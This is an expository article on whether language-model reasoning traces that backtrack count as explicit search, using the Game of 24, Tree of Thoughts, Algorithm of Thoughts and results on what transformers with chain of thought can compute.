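# Whether written-out reasoning with backtracking counts as explicit search in language models

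## What a reasoning trace must do to count as search

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. Some decoding methods keep several candidate continuations, but as Sharon (2026) notes in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, they rank the candidates by how likely the wording is, not by progress towards a solution. If a user asks for working before the answer, the model writes intermediate steps first, which researchers call a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Developers trained reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write long traces before they answer, sometimes thousands of tokens. They did this largely with reinforcement learning, which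 rewards outputs that end in a correct answer.

In these traces a model often tries an idea, rejects it and goes back to try another. That looks like search, the family of algorithms behind chess programs and route planners. In a related technique, Tree of Thoughts prompting, a separate program arranges the model's steps in an actual tree. Researchers in AI and cognitive science have long modelled planning as search through a tree of possible futures, and many hold that a system without such lookahead does not plan, however good its answers are. So the argument over whether language models can plan depends partly on whether their traces count as search.

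### Search on a four-number puzzle

In the Game of 24, a player is given four numbers and has to write an expression that uses each exactly once and equals 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses 4, 9, 10 and 13 as its example. A *state* is a complete description of the problem at one point, which here is the numbers left. A move replaces two of those numbers with their sum, difference, product or quotient. After three moves one number remains, and the player has succeeded if it is 24.

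Four numbers form six pairs, and four operations on each pair make 24 possible first moves (counting one order for each subtraction and division). Three numbers allow 12 moves and two allow 4, so there are 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 ways through the puzzle. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) gives the same figure for four-number Countdown, a version of the game in which the target varies. Here is part of one search:

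| Move | Numbers left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 9, 10, 13 | |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | Go on |
| 13 + 13 = 26 | 10, 26 | Can only give 36, 16, 260 or 2.6: dead end |
| Go back | 10, 13, 13 | All other combinations fail too: dead end |
| Go back | 4, 9, 10, 13 | Try a different first move |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Go on |
| 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | Can only give 18, 2, 80 or 1.25: dead end |
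| Go back | 4, 4, 10 | Try a different second move |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | Go on |
| 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | Solved |

A *branch* is one continuation from a state, with everything explored beneath it. *Backtracking* is returning to an earlier state to try a different continuation. The game can no longer be won after the opening 4 + 9, but a solver can discover this only by exploring that branch or by correctly judging the state 10, 13, 13 without exploring further.

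The textbook section *A Generic Searching Algorithm* describes the procedure that search algorithms share. The algorithm keeps a frontier, the set of partial paths that might still lead to a goal. At first the frontier holds only the starting state. The algorithm takes a path off the frontier, extends it by one move in each available way, puts the results back and repeats. Search algorithms differ in how they choose which path to take next.

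Depth-first search takes the newest path, as in the table. It needs little memory because it stores only the current path and the options it passed on the way. But it can spend a long time on a bad opening. There are 48 ways to finish after 4 + 9, and a depth-first search with no way to judge which states are promising tries all of them before it tries another opening. Breadth-first search takes the oldest path, so it makes all 24 first moves, then all 288 second moves, before any third move. Its usual advantage is that it finds the shortest solution first, but that doesn't help here because every solution takes exactly three moves.

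Best-first search follows whichever path looks most promising, so it needs an *evaluator* to score states, which can be a formula, a trained network or a prompted language model. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trained a small language model on written-out searches. One of its evaluators was the gap between the target and the sum of the remaining numbers. On the puzzle this puts 10, 13, 13 at a distance of 12 and 4, 4, 10 at a distance of 6, so the search rightly postpones 4 + 9. One move later, the same formula wrongly ranks the hopeless pair 8 and 10 (distance 6) above the winning pair 4 and 6 (distance 14), because a sum ignores multiplication. Search is needed partly to correct such errors, since an evaluator only estimates which states will lead to a solution.

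Any of these searches can be written as plain text. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a depth-first example that makes 10 from 2, 3 and 5. Its lines show the current state, the operation being tried, the resulting numbers, a comparison with the target, and the node the search returns to. The search tries 2 × 5 and 2 × 3, both dead ends, before reaching 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10. This is *explicit search* in its plainest form, because the states and alternatives are written out. A reasoning model's ordinary prose has no such labels, so a reader needs a test before calling it search.

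### The lookahead criterion

Under the usual test, the *lookahead criterion*, a system plans only if it generates possible courses of action, evaluates where they lead, and uses that evaluation to choose among them before it commits. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. Earlier definitions also required an explicit model of the world, like the one in the game-playing program MuZero. Bush and colleagues accept any means of predicting consequences, because the network they studied, which plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, has no such model. They could read the network's intended moves from its internal activity, found that it replaced infeasible routes with longer ones that worked, and steered its behaviour by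 altering the plans.

The criterion excludes heuristics that respond only to the present position, such as playing a knight fork in chess because the pieces stand in the right geometric pattern. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such heuristics with look-ahead, which is reasoning about moves one will make later. Because either could produce strong play, Jenner and colleagues looked inside the network of the chess engine Leela, running without its external search. On hard puzzles, a simple probe of the network's activity recovered the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, and disturbing the relevant activity made the network worse at choosing its immediate move.

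Neither of these networks writes anything. A system can look ahead without a trace, then, and a language model might search internally while its trace records something else. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of a model that reasons without words, raises this possibility for chains of thought, which may in its phrase be "a lossy narration of a search process". That is a conjecture about models other than the one the study decoded. It does, however, show why the claim about written traces needs its own conditions. There are four:

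1. The trace represents alternative futures.
2. The states it contains are the ones that those moves really produce.
3. What a branch reveals affects what the model explores next.
4. The evaluations decide the final choice.

Backtracking phrases are weak evidence that a trace contains alternatives, since a model that writes "wait, let me check" may then repeat its earlier reasoning. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) used mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, and located the points in traces where a model had proposed an answer and could plausibly have stopped. The traces contained eight such proposals on average, but in about 87% of traces all the proposals were the same answer. Much of the backtracking was evidently checking. The count excludes false starts between proposals, so some of these traces may have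 branched in ways it did not detect.

Correct states matter because nothing outside the trace keeps track of them. A conventional search program gets the result of each move from code that implements the rules, whereas the model that Gandhi and colleagues trained has to work out each result itself, including the arithmetic. Suppose a model writes "13 − 9 = 4, left: 4, 9, 10" when the numbers left should be 4, 4 and 10. It has kept the 9 it just used and dropped a 4, so anything it then finds out about those three numbers has no bearing on the original problem. An occasional error of this kind seems forgivable, but if such errors are common, the model is searching a different problem from the one it was given.

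The requirement that one branch affect the next belongs more to search than to planning. Bush and colleagues do not strictly require it. By their standard, a system that wrote out five complete plans, scored each and took the best would be planning, even though no plan influenced another. But people who cite backtracking as evidence of search are claiming that failure redirects the model. After 4 + 9 fails, the model should try something else *because* it failed. If the model would have written the same next attempt whatever the failed branch had shown, it made a series of attempts without searching across those branches.

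The hardest thing to establish by reading a trace is whether its evaluations decide the final choice. A model can consider three moves in its trace, call one the best and choose it, even though it would have chosen the same move without a trace. Testing this requires changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes, much as Bush and colleagues altered plans inside their Sokoban network.

### Why a poor search still counts

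The four conditions do not require efficiency. A common and often justified complaint is that reasoning traces overlook obvious options and repeat themselves, but this is a complaint about the quality of the search. *Systematic search* keeps track of what it has explored, so that it neither misses reachable options nor repeats them needlessly. *Local Search*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, explains that systematic search of a finite space will either find a solution or report that none exists. The section then turns to methods for spaces too large to search this way, which aim to find solutions without covering the space systematically.

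Hill climbing is the simplest of them. It starts from a complete candidate, makes a small change, keeps the change if the result is better, and stops when no small change helps. On the puzzle it might reach 13 + 9 + 10 ÷ 4 = 24.5. Replacing any one of the three operations makes the result worse (the nearest alternative is 28), so the climb ends there, 0.5 from the target but with an expression very different from the solution, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). The usual remedy, which the same textbook describes under *Randomized Algorithms*, is to restart from a random candidate. Even with restarts, hill climbing can reach the same wrong expression repeatedly, and it can never prove that a puzzle has no solution. Textbooks still class it as search, reasonably, because it compares alternatives, computes their values correctly, restarts when a climb fails, and returns the best candidate it found.

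Sharon describes Reflexion and Self-Refine, two methods in which a model drafts a whole answer, criticises it and revises it, as hill climbing over complete solutions. A reasoning trace that proposes an answer, finds a fault and patches it has the same structure. Depth-first search is the wrong standard for such a trace, which would look disorganised by comparison. A trace can therefore be a search even if it fails the formal definition of systematic exploration in Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli's *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025). It stops counting as search when its steps are no longer connected, for example when its states are fictitious or when a failed attempt has no effect on what follows.

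### Simulated moves and committed ones

A language model can only add to its text, but it does not follow that the model has committed to the move its tokens describe. This answers another objection, that a language model cannot take anything back. Sharon makes a version of this objection about chain-of-thought prompting. He says the model commits to each reasoning step once it has generated it, and early errors carry through to the end.

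*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses four-in-a-row games in which a model writes its trace and then submits a row and a column. Only the submission changes the board, so everything before it is hypothetical. The model can write that it might play in the corner, note that the opponent would block, and play elsewhere. Under the lookahead criterion, the corner move is a simulated move, and a later sentence is enough to abandon it. The abandoned text stays in the model's context and can influence later tokens, whereas a search program can discard a branch entirely. This may make the search worse, but the corner move is still only simulated.

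Mathematics is harder to classify because a step in the trace can be both exploration and part of the solution. When a model simplifies an equation in its trace, it carries out the simplification rather than predicting the result of doing so later, and if the step is correct, it goes into the solution. Chen and colleagues draw a related distinction between planning, which requires weighing sequences of future actions, and tasks that aim for a single correct answer. In the second kind of task, once a derivation succeeds, the model may have no alternatives to weigh.

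One can still call it search when a model drops a substitution and returns to an earlier equation. Yao and colleagues take their framework from Allen Newell and his collaborators, who from the 1950s onwards described problem solving as search through a space of partial solutions, and by that standard the model has backtracked. Lookahead is difficult to show. The model may have picked the substitution because it had worked out where it would lead, or it may just have tried it, and the finished text can be identical in both cases. The Game of 24 has some of the same ambiguity, since the steps that reach 24 are themselves the answer. Games with an opponent give clearer evidence of lookahead, although they are further from what people mostly use reasoning models for.

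### Four views of the same traces

Gandhi and colleagues argue that a trace can be a search carried out in text, because a model can learn to solve problems by writing states, dead ends and backtracking into one string. Lu and colleagues argue that current reasoning models search badly, wandering through the space of solutions in a way that works well enough on small problems but fails on large ones. According to Chen and colleagues, Kambhampati and others are more sceptical and hold that token-by-token generation cannot support systematic search and backtracking. On this view, a trace imitates the form of search, but pattern completion better explains the output. Chen and colleagues themselves studied four-in-a-row and conclude that the traces contain lookahead, but that the deeper part of it does not guide the choice of move.

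Only the sceptical position denies outright that traces are search. Lu and colleagues dispute the quality of the exploration, but a trace could have every flaw they describe and still determine the answer. Chen and colleagues' finding concerns the step from exploration to decision, where even a well-organised search can fail to affect the answer.

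## Tree of Thoughts: search run by a program outside the model

Yao and colleagues published Tree of Thoughts in 2023, before reasoning models existed. In this method, an ordinary program called the *controller* sends GPT-4 many short prompts and assembles the replies into a tree of partial solutions. The program stores this tree, so nobody has to interpret a trace to find the search. The method is clearly explicit search, and the dispute is over how much of that search to credit to the model.

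### The prompts and the loops

Yao and colleagues call each step in the tree a thought. A thought is a piece of text small enough for the model to produce several different versions, but large enough for it to judge whether a version is useful. In the Game of 24 a thought is one line of arithmetic, and in a crossword it is one word.

For the Game of 24, the controller uses two prompts. One, the *propose prompt*, shows the model the remaining numbers and asks for possible next steps. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one line of the reply might be "13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4 4 10)". So the model both suggests each move and calculates its result.

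The *value prompt* gives the model a set of remaining numbers to rate as sure, maybe or impossible, depending on whether they can reach 24. The model tries a few combinations before answering. It can rate 5, 5 and 14 as sure because they add up to 24, and 1, 2 and 3 as impossible because they are too small. The controller collects three ratings of each state and combines them into a score.

A breadth-first loop connects the two prompts:

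```
states = [the four starting numbers]
repeat 3 times:
    candidates = every state the model proposes from any of the states
    score each candidate from three of the model's ratings
    states = the 5 candidates with the best scores
return the answer from the best state
```

A complete breadth-first search of the puzzle would generate 24 + 288 + 1,152 = 1,464 states. This loop generates at most 24 + 60 + 20 = 104, because it expands only five states at the second move and five at the third. The method is usually called beam search. As Sharon points out, beam search does not backtrack, because the controller never returns to a state that has dropped out of the best five. The best-known result for Tree of Thoughts therefore involves no backtracking.

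For 5 × 5 crosswords Yao and colleagues used a depth-first loop, which does backtrack:

```
explore(state):
    if the state is complete: record it and return
    for each next state the model proposes, most promising first:
        if the model's rating of it is above a threshold:
            explore(next state)
```

When no proposal passes the threshold, the search returns to the previous state and tries the next proposal there. After each word, the controller works out which letters are fixed and prompts the model to assess whether each remaining clue can still be filled. If the model rates any clue impossible to fill, the controller abandons the branch.

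This search got 60% of the words right and solved 4 of 20 puzzles, while chain-of-thought prompting got about 16% of the words right. When Yao and colleagues removed backtracking, the share of correct words fell to 20%. This probably overstates the value of backtracking, because the version without it stopped after 20 steps, while the full search could take 100.

### The Game of 24 result

Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 in May 2023 on 100 fairly hard puzzles, ranked 901 to 1,000 out of 1,362 by how long people take to solve them.

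| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9% |
| At least one correct answer in 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 1 state per move | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 5 states per move | 74% |

The 49% is a fairer baseline for the tree's 74% than the commonly quoted 4%, which comes from one short response that used far less computation. A hundred chains of thought used about 6,700 generated tokens per puzzle and the tree about 5,500. The 49% also favors the chains, since it counts a puzzle as solved if any of the hundred was right. The tree still solved 25 percentage points more of the puzzles, so its advantage was more than extra attempts. About 60% of the chains made the puzzle unsolvable with their first step. An independent chain cannot recover from that, but the controller compares several first steps before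 it discards any.

Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues (2023) ran Tree of Thoughts themselves for *Algorithm of Thoughts* and counted the model calls. Their run solved 69% of the puzzles with an average of 109.1 queries per puzzle, although elsewhere they put the number at several hundred. The figures may differ only in what counts as a query. A full search of one puzzle needs 11 requests for proposals, one for the start and five for each later move, so about 98 of the 109 queries would be requests for ratings. If each of those returned three ratings, the model produced roughly 300 replies per puzzle.

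### Whose lookahead it is

Tree of Thoughts meets the four conditions for search in a written trace through different components.

| Condition | What meets it in the Game of 24 |
|---|---|
| Alternative futures are represented | The model proposes them and the controller stores them |
| States are the ones the moves really produce | The model does the arithmetic |
| One branch affects what is explored next | The controller compares the model's ratings and drops the weaker states |
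| Evaluations decide the final choice | The controller's code takes the best-rated state |

The last condition holds by construction, because the code has no other way to choose. The combined system also meets the lookahead criterion, since it generates continuations, rates them, and uses the ratings before it submits an expression.

Sharon's formal treatment supports the view that this lookahead belongs only to the combined system. He describes Tree of Thoughts as heuristic search, with a state space, a successor function that returns the states one move away, a cost, a heuristic and a goal test. The model supplies the successor function and usually the heuristic. A separate search agent holds the frontier, selects the next state, prunes and backtracks. Sharon calls the model "stateless" because it carries nothing over from one call to the next, so every prompt has to include the relevant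 information about the current branch. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 rates the state 4, 4 and 10 without any record of the branch containing 10, 13 and 13. Replacing the beam search with a depth-first search requires no change to the model. On this argument, GPT-4 is comparable to the distance formula in a route planner, which does not itself plan routes.

In one of Sharon's examples, the model does even less of the search. The task is Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks. The model only proposes three continuations of a plan and estimates distances to the goal. A separate validator rejects one continuation because it illegally moves a block that has another block on top of it, and a simulator confirms that one of the others reaches the goal.

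But the model does more than the comparison with a formula suggests. When GPT-4 rates 5, 5 and 14, it writes out a continuation that reaches 24 and bases its rating on that result. This is lookahead by the report's criterion, and it happens within a single response. The controller contains no knowledge of arithmetic or of what makes a position promising, so if GPT-4's ratings were random, it would keep five states at random.

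Both arguments are sound because they concern lookahead at different scales. The model, as prompted, looks one or two moves ahead when it rates a state, while the controller compares whole branches over three moves. The 74% result is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 could plan on its own. It also doesn't show that GPT-4 couldn't, since the model never got to manage the tree.

### How accurate the evaluator has to be

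The controller's choices depend entirely on the ratings it receives. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this matters when models write database queries and solve school mathematics problems with short Python programs. It compares tree search with *re-ranking*, in which the model writes several complete programs and an evaluator picks one, and with a method that repeatedly revises a complete program.

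The first experiments used artificial evaluators whose accuracy could be set. Each evaluator checked the correct answer, then returned the true score with a chosen probability and the reverse score otherwise. Tree search did worse than both simpler methods when the evaluator's accuracy was 80% or below, but at 90% its performance rose sharply and it began to beat them.

A rough calculation suggests why tree search is so sensitive to evaluator errors. Re-ranking relies on the evaluator once, at the end, while a search that keeps one state at each of three moves relies on it three times. If errors are independent, an evaluator that is right 80% of the time keeps the search on a correct path in only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of cases, and one that is right 90% of the time does so in 73%. Keeping five states reduces the effect, which may partly explain why the wider beam did so much better than the narrow one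 in the Game of 24.

Chen, White and colleagues then tested real models on pairs of correct and incorrect programs, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4-Turbo gave the correct program the higher score about 76% of the time for database queries and 94% of the time for mathematics. CodeLlama-13B, the smaller model that also wrote the programs, did so between 49% and 62% of the time. With evaluators like these, tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods and brought negligible gains.

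Even a perfect evaluator can be unhelpful if it recognises only finished solutions. On one set of database questions, Chen, White and colleagues examined 25 cases where tree search failed and the revision method succeeded, although both had the true scores. In 12 of them, tree search had chosen wrongly between steps with equal scores. This can happen early in the search, when it has not yet found a correct program and every step scores zero.

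The crossword experiments show the same weakness in a real evaluator. GPT-4 sometimes labelled a clue impossible because it did not recognise a rare word, and the controller then discarded a correct branch. Without pruning, the search reached the full solution of four puzzles, three of which it could not solve with pruning. But the share of correct words fell from 60% to about 42%, so pruning on GPT-4's flawed judgements was still much better than not pruning.

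Yao and colleagues would reply that ratings need only be roughly right, and their experiments with a weaker model support this for the Game of 24. Success fell from 74% to 64% when GPT-3.5 rated the moves GPT-4 proposed, and to 31% when the models swapped roles. So on this puzzle, proposing good moves mattered more than rating them well. This is compatible with the 90% threshold, which comes from tasks where the evaluator must judge a program, a much harder job than checking whether two or three numbers can make 24.

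More recent work mostly finds that whether tree search helps depends on the task. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that it works best where something can reliably check a finished answer or tell good candidates from bad, as in mathematics and programming. They cite typical gains of 10–40% over greedy decoding, in which the model writes one answer from its most probable tokens. Greedy decoding is a weak baseline, however, because it uses so little computation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, *Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning* (2024) reports 83.0% for Tree of Thoughts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at about 10,800 tokens per problem. Taking the majority answer from 32 independent chains reached 87.3% with about half the tokens.

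The Game of 24 gave the opposite result because its chains nearly always failed, so a majority vote had few correct answers to count. The Llama model solved about 77% of the GSM8K problems with a single chain, so correct answers could outvote the errors.

### Fewer calls and lost guarantees

A search algorithm is *sound* if every solution it returns is correct, and *complete* if it finds a solution whenever one exists. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) argue that recent methods of planning with language models give up both properties and are inefficient.

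In the Game of 24, soundness is easy to restore because a few lines of code can check whether an expression equals 24. Completeness is harder to restore because the model may never propose the one opening move that works, or may rate the resulting state too low for the controller to keep. Running the search again might help, since the model can propose different moves, but this randomness is a problem for theory. Sharon notes that most proofs of completeness assume that a state always has the same successors.

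The heuristic also doesn't guarantee that the search will find the shortest solution. Algorithms such as A* always find the shortest path to a solution if their heuristic never overestimates the remaining distance. None of the systems Sharon surveys calculates its heuristic from the rules of the problem, and a model's estimate may not meet this condition. This doesn't matter for the Game of 24, where every solution takes three moves, but it would matter to anyone who needed the shortest plan.

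Katz and colleagues instead have the model write code for the parts of a search program, which an ordinary search algorithm can then run without calling the model for each state. For the Game of 24, a correct function listing the legal moves would let a computer check all 1,152 routes almost instantly. The guarantee depends on the code being right. Katz told VentureBeat, in *AutoToS makes LLM planning fast, accurate and inexpensive*, that the original method assumed a human expert would check the code and give the model feedback. Its successor, AutoToS, replaces the expert with unit tests and debugging statements.

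This method is better wherever the rules fit into a short program. It is less useful for crosswords, where the difficulty is knowing which words fit a clue, and for prose, because code cannot test whether a passage is coherent. It also removes the model from the search, so its success is not evidence about whether language models look ahead.

Pendurkar and Sharon (2025), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, keep the model in the loop and drop the separate requests for ratings. A language model already assigns a probability to everything it writes, and they use this to guide the search. Their method adapts Levin Tree Search, an existing algorithm that always expands the state with the lowest value of

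cost(*s*) = *g*(*s*) / *π*(*s*)

where *g*(*s*) is the number of steps taken to reach state *s*, and *π*(*s*) is the probability the model gives to that whole sequence of steps. The search follows a likely path until it becomes long or improbable enough for another branch to be cheaper. That makes it less likely than depth-first search to get stuck in a bad opening.

The formula also limits how many states the search expands. Suppose the lowest value it gives any finished answer in the tree is *c*. Every state the search expands before reaching that answer has a value of at most *c*, so its depth is at most *c* times its probability. The ends of the explored branches are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 and their depths to at most *c*. The search therefore expands at most *c* states. If the model gives each step of a three-step answer a probability of 0.5, the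 limit is 3 / 0.125 = 24 expansions. At 0.9 per step, it is about 4.

The guarantee is only that the search reaches some answer, which may be wrong. It applies only to the part of the tree that the model sampled, with at most three continuations per state in the experiments.

Within those limits, Levin Tree Search matched or beat depth-first search in every setting Pendurkar and Sharon tested. They used small open models and a budget large enough for depth-first search to finish every problem. The largest gain was on PrOntoQA, a test of multi-step logical deduction, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 70.4% with Levin Tree Search and 49.0% with depth-first search. On Blocksworld problems needing 12 steps, the same model scored 6.5% and zero, respectively, so a better search order could not make up for a weak model. Pendurkar and Sharon left out the Game of 24 because more than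 40% of the moves from their smallest model were invalid.

### The whole tree in one response

In all of these methods, a program manages the tree. Sel and colleagues removed the program with their Algorithm of Thoughts prompt, which contains five solved puzzles, each with a written-out search that includes the failed attempts. The model has to continue in the same style, proposing moves, tracking the numbers left, dropping dead ends and recognising a solution, all in one response.

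For 11, 10, 5 and 1, GPT-4 began with 11 − 1, which leaves 10, 10 and 5. Its fifth choice of first step was 11 + 1, which leaves 12, 10 and 5. It tried 12 + 10, listed the possible results of combining 22 and 5, and found no 24. It did the same for 12 − 10. Then it tried 12 × 10 = 120, found that 120 ÷ 5 = 24, and wrote the answer. Unlike the beam search, this is depth-first search with backtracking, and the tree is recorded only in the text.

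GPT-4 solved 71% of the Game of 24 puzzles this way, with one query per puzzle. Sel and colleagues' own run of Tree of Thoughts solved 69% and generated more than five times as many tokens. Yao and colleagues had reported 74% for Tree of Thoughts, so the results don't clearly favor either method. With the new prompt, Claude 3 solved 68% and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 55%. GPT-3.5 solved only 3%, but this rose to 63% after Sel and colleagues fine-tuned it on 900 examples. They warn that models weaker than GPT-4 may gain less from the prompt.

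The crossword comparison is less reliable. Sel and colleagues report that the single-response method got 52% of words correct, against 46.5% for Tree of Thoughts, and they attribute the second figure to Yao and colleagues. But the published Tree of Thoughts paper gives 60%, which would put the single-response method behind.

These results weaken the argument that only the combined system can search. With no controller, GPT-4 carried out a small search and kept track of it well enough to match a search that used about a hundred calls. It also visited fewer states than a conventional depth-first search, which Sel and colleagues take as a sign that the model was also judging which moves were promising. The examples in the prompt may partly explain these results, because the researchers wrote down their own searches and so demonstrated human judgement about where to start as well as how to backtrack.

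The errors show what the controller had been doing. In 3% of puzzles, GPT-4 wrote the solution but kept searching, and in another 4% it had the right steps but wrote the final expression incorrectly. A program that checks each state for 24 and assembles the answer from the stored path would make neither mistake. In a further 9%, GPT-4 reached the token limit before finding a solution, because every dead end in a single response remains in the text and counts toward that limit.

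## What theory says about searching in a single stream of text

GPT-4's Algorithm of Thoughts responses show that a language model can carry out a small search without a controller. Theory can address whether larger searches are possible in a single stream of text, and what resources they would require. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network, so the theory concerns what a transformer can compute when it writes text before answering. Whether training produces a model that actually searches is a separate question, with less encouraging answers.

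### How written steps add computing power

A transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. A layer can combine information from many tokens at once, but the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another in a single pass. Search needs long chains of dependent operations, since a solver cannot explore what follows 13 − 9 until it has worked out which numbers are left. Once the model has written those numbers down, it can start from them in its next pass. The text serves as memory, and each new token adds another pass through the layers.

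Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much chain of thought adds to what transformers can compute. One of their test problems is directed graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a list of one-way links between points contains a route from the start to the goal. It is one of the simplest search problems.

| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
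|---|---|
| None | Too little for directed connectivity |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at most, and still not directed connectivity |
| About *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can solve |
| About *n*² | Directed connectivity |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P, those a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limits in the first two rows depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists accept but nobody has proved. For the positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, using one token per step. The machine's memory is spread over the earlier tokens, and the transformer retrieves what it needs through attention, which can draw on any earlier part of the text.

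The proof assumes a somewhat idealised transformer. It spreads its attention evenly over the best-matching tokens and ignores all others, whereas a real model gives every token some weight. Its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, and its masking and normalisation differ slightly from the usual design. The limits on what transformers can do hold without these design changes. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result by Li and colleagues that, at fixed precision, a constant-depth transformer with a chain of thought can solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

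As far as anyone knows, many of the problems people solve by search are not in P. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem consists of a set of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. Nobody knows a method that avoids exponential time in the worst case.

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, proved that a transformer with seven layers can solve such problems by writing out a backtracking search. The model assumes a value for one variable and writes down any values that follow from it. For example, if *a* and *b* are false, the clause "*a* or *b* or *c*" forces *c* to be true. When the assigned values make a clause false, the model writes a backtrack marker and tries the opposite assumption. They also built a version for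 up to 20 variables, with weights set by a program instead of by training. It gave the right verdict on every formula in their tests.

This trace meets all four conditions for search. It contains alternatives, its states are correct, a contradiction changes what it tries next, and the model takes its verdict from the assignment it has written. So generating text token by token doesn't rule out explicit search, or even systematic search.

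The construction has two limitations. Each maximum problem size needs its own model, because the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of variables. And with *p* variables the trace may need up to *p* × 2^(*p*+1) tokens, which is about 42 million for 20 variables. In practice, deduction removed most of the tree, and Pan and colleagues found that no trace in their tests exceeded 8*p* × 2^(0.08*p*) tokens, or about 485 for 20 variables. This limit still grows exponentially, but any search program faces the same difficulty on SAT.

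### A medium that never erases

A conventional depth-first search keeps its current path on a stack. When a branch fails, the program removes the top entry to restore the previous state. A language model can return to an earlier state in two ways. It can write the state out again, which uses tokens and risks copying it wrongly. Or it can attend back to the place where the state first appeared, which requires picking it out from among many similar states, some of them on abandoned branches. Pan and colleagues' construction uses the first method. It reads the current assignment from the text after the latest backtrack marker, so the model has to restate the parts of the assignment it keeps after backtracking.

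Generating text also doesn't enforce a list of visited states. A program can check each new state against such a list and avoid expanding duplicates. A transformer can attend to its earlier attempts, but ordinary generation does not stop it from repeating one. Lu and colleagues suggest the missing stack and the missing list as possible causes of the faulty backtracking and repetition they found in real traces.

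Each step also takes more computation as the text grows, because every new token attends to all the tokens before it. The total computation for attention therefore grows with the square of the length. A trace of 10,000 tokens involves about 50 million pairs of tokens, and one of 20,000 about 200 million. Abandoned branches add to this computation until the trace ends, because later tokens still attend to them.

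In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a written search is no longer needed as the search goes on. Their models mark where a subproblem begins and where its answer is. Once the answer is complete, a fixed rule outside the model deletes the working and keeps only the answer. On SAT problems with 10 variables, this cut the longest context from 13,804 tokens to 2,507. On a harder relative of SAT, in which the formula must hold for every value of some variables, the longest context fell from 151,661 tokens to 649.

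Erasure also improved accuracy. On the 10-variable SAT problems, which have yes-or-no answers, a small transformer trained with erasure was right every time, while one that kept the whole trace was right 50% of the time. Both were perfect on problems with up to five variables.

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove this advantage formally. They compare an ordinary chain of thought with a *recursive model*, which can call itself on a subproblem in a fresh context and get back only the answer. With room for *S* tokens, a chain of thought can solve any problem that takes about *S* steps, but none that takes much more than *S*² steps. A recursive model can solve problems whose running time is exponential in *S*. Recursion reduces how much text the model must have in view at once, but the total number of tokens can still be exponential, and may increase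 if the model solves the same subproblem repeatedly.

A single stream of text has no built-in stack, but Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that a transformer can recover one if the trace marks where each subproblem opens and closes. A transformer reading the whole trace can work out which subproblem is currently open and then behave exactly as a recursive model would, with only a constant number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. Searching in a single stream is still inefficient, but a transformer can represent the bookkeeping with a modest increase in size.

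### Whether transformers learn to search

All of these constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Pan and colleagues tested this by training models of 70 and 160 million parameters on half a million written SAT searches. The models answered correctly more than 99% of the time on formulas with as many variables as the training set, even when the formulas came from a different distribution. Every step of the trace was also valid in 86% to 99% of cases, depending on the data. Performance fell sharply on formulas with more variables than those in training.

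In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) first studied graph search without any written steps. They gave small transformers a graph, a start and a goal, and trained them to name the next point on a route. Random graphs made poor training data because the right move rarely depended on looking more than a step or two ahead. When the researchers balanced the data so that every lookahead distance was equally common and shortcuts were useless, a six-layer model became almost perfect. A model trained on lookahead distances up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but no longer distances.

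They altered the network's internal activity and found evidence that it stores, for each point in the graph, the set of points reachable from that point. Each layer merges overlapping sets, so a set can double in size from one layer to the next. This is real search, but it happens in parallel inside the network and isn't written out in the text.

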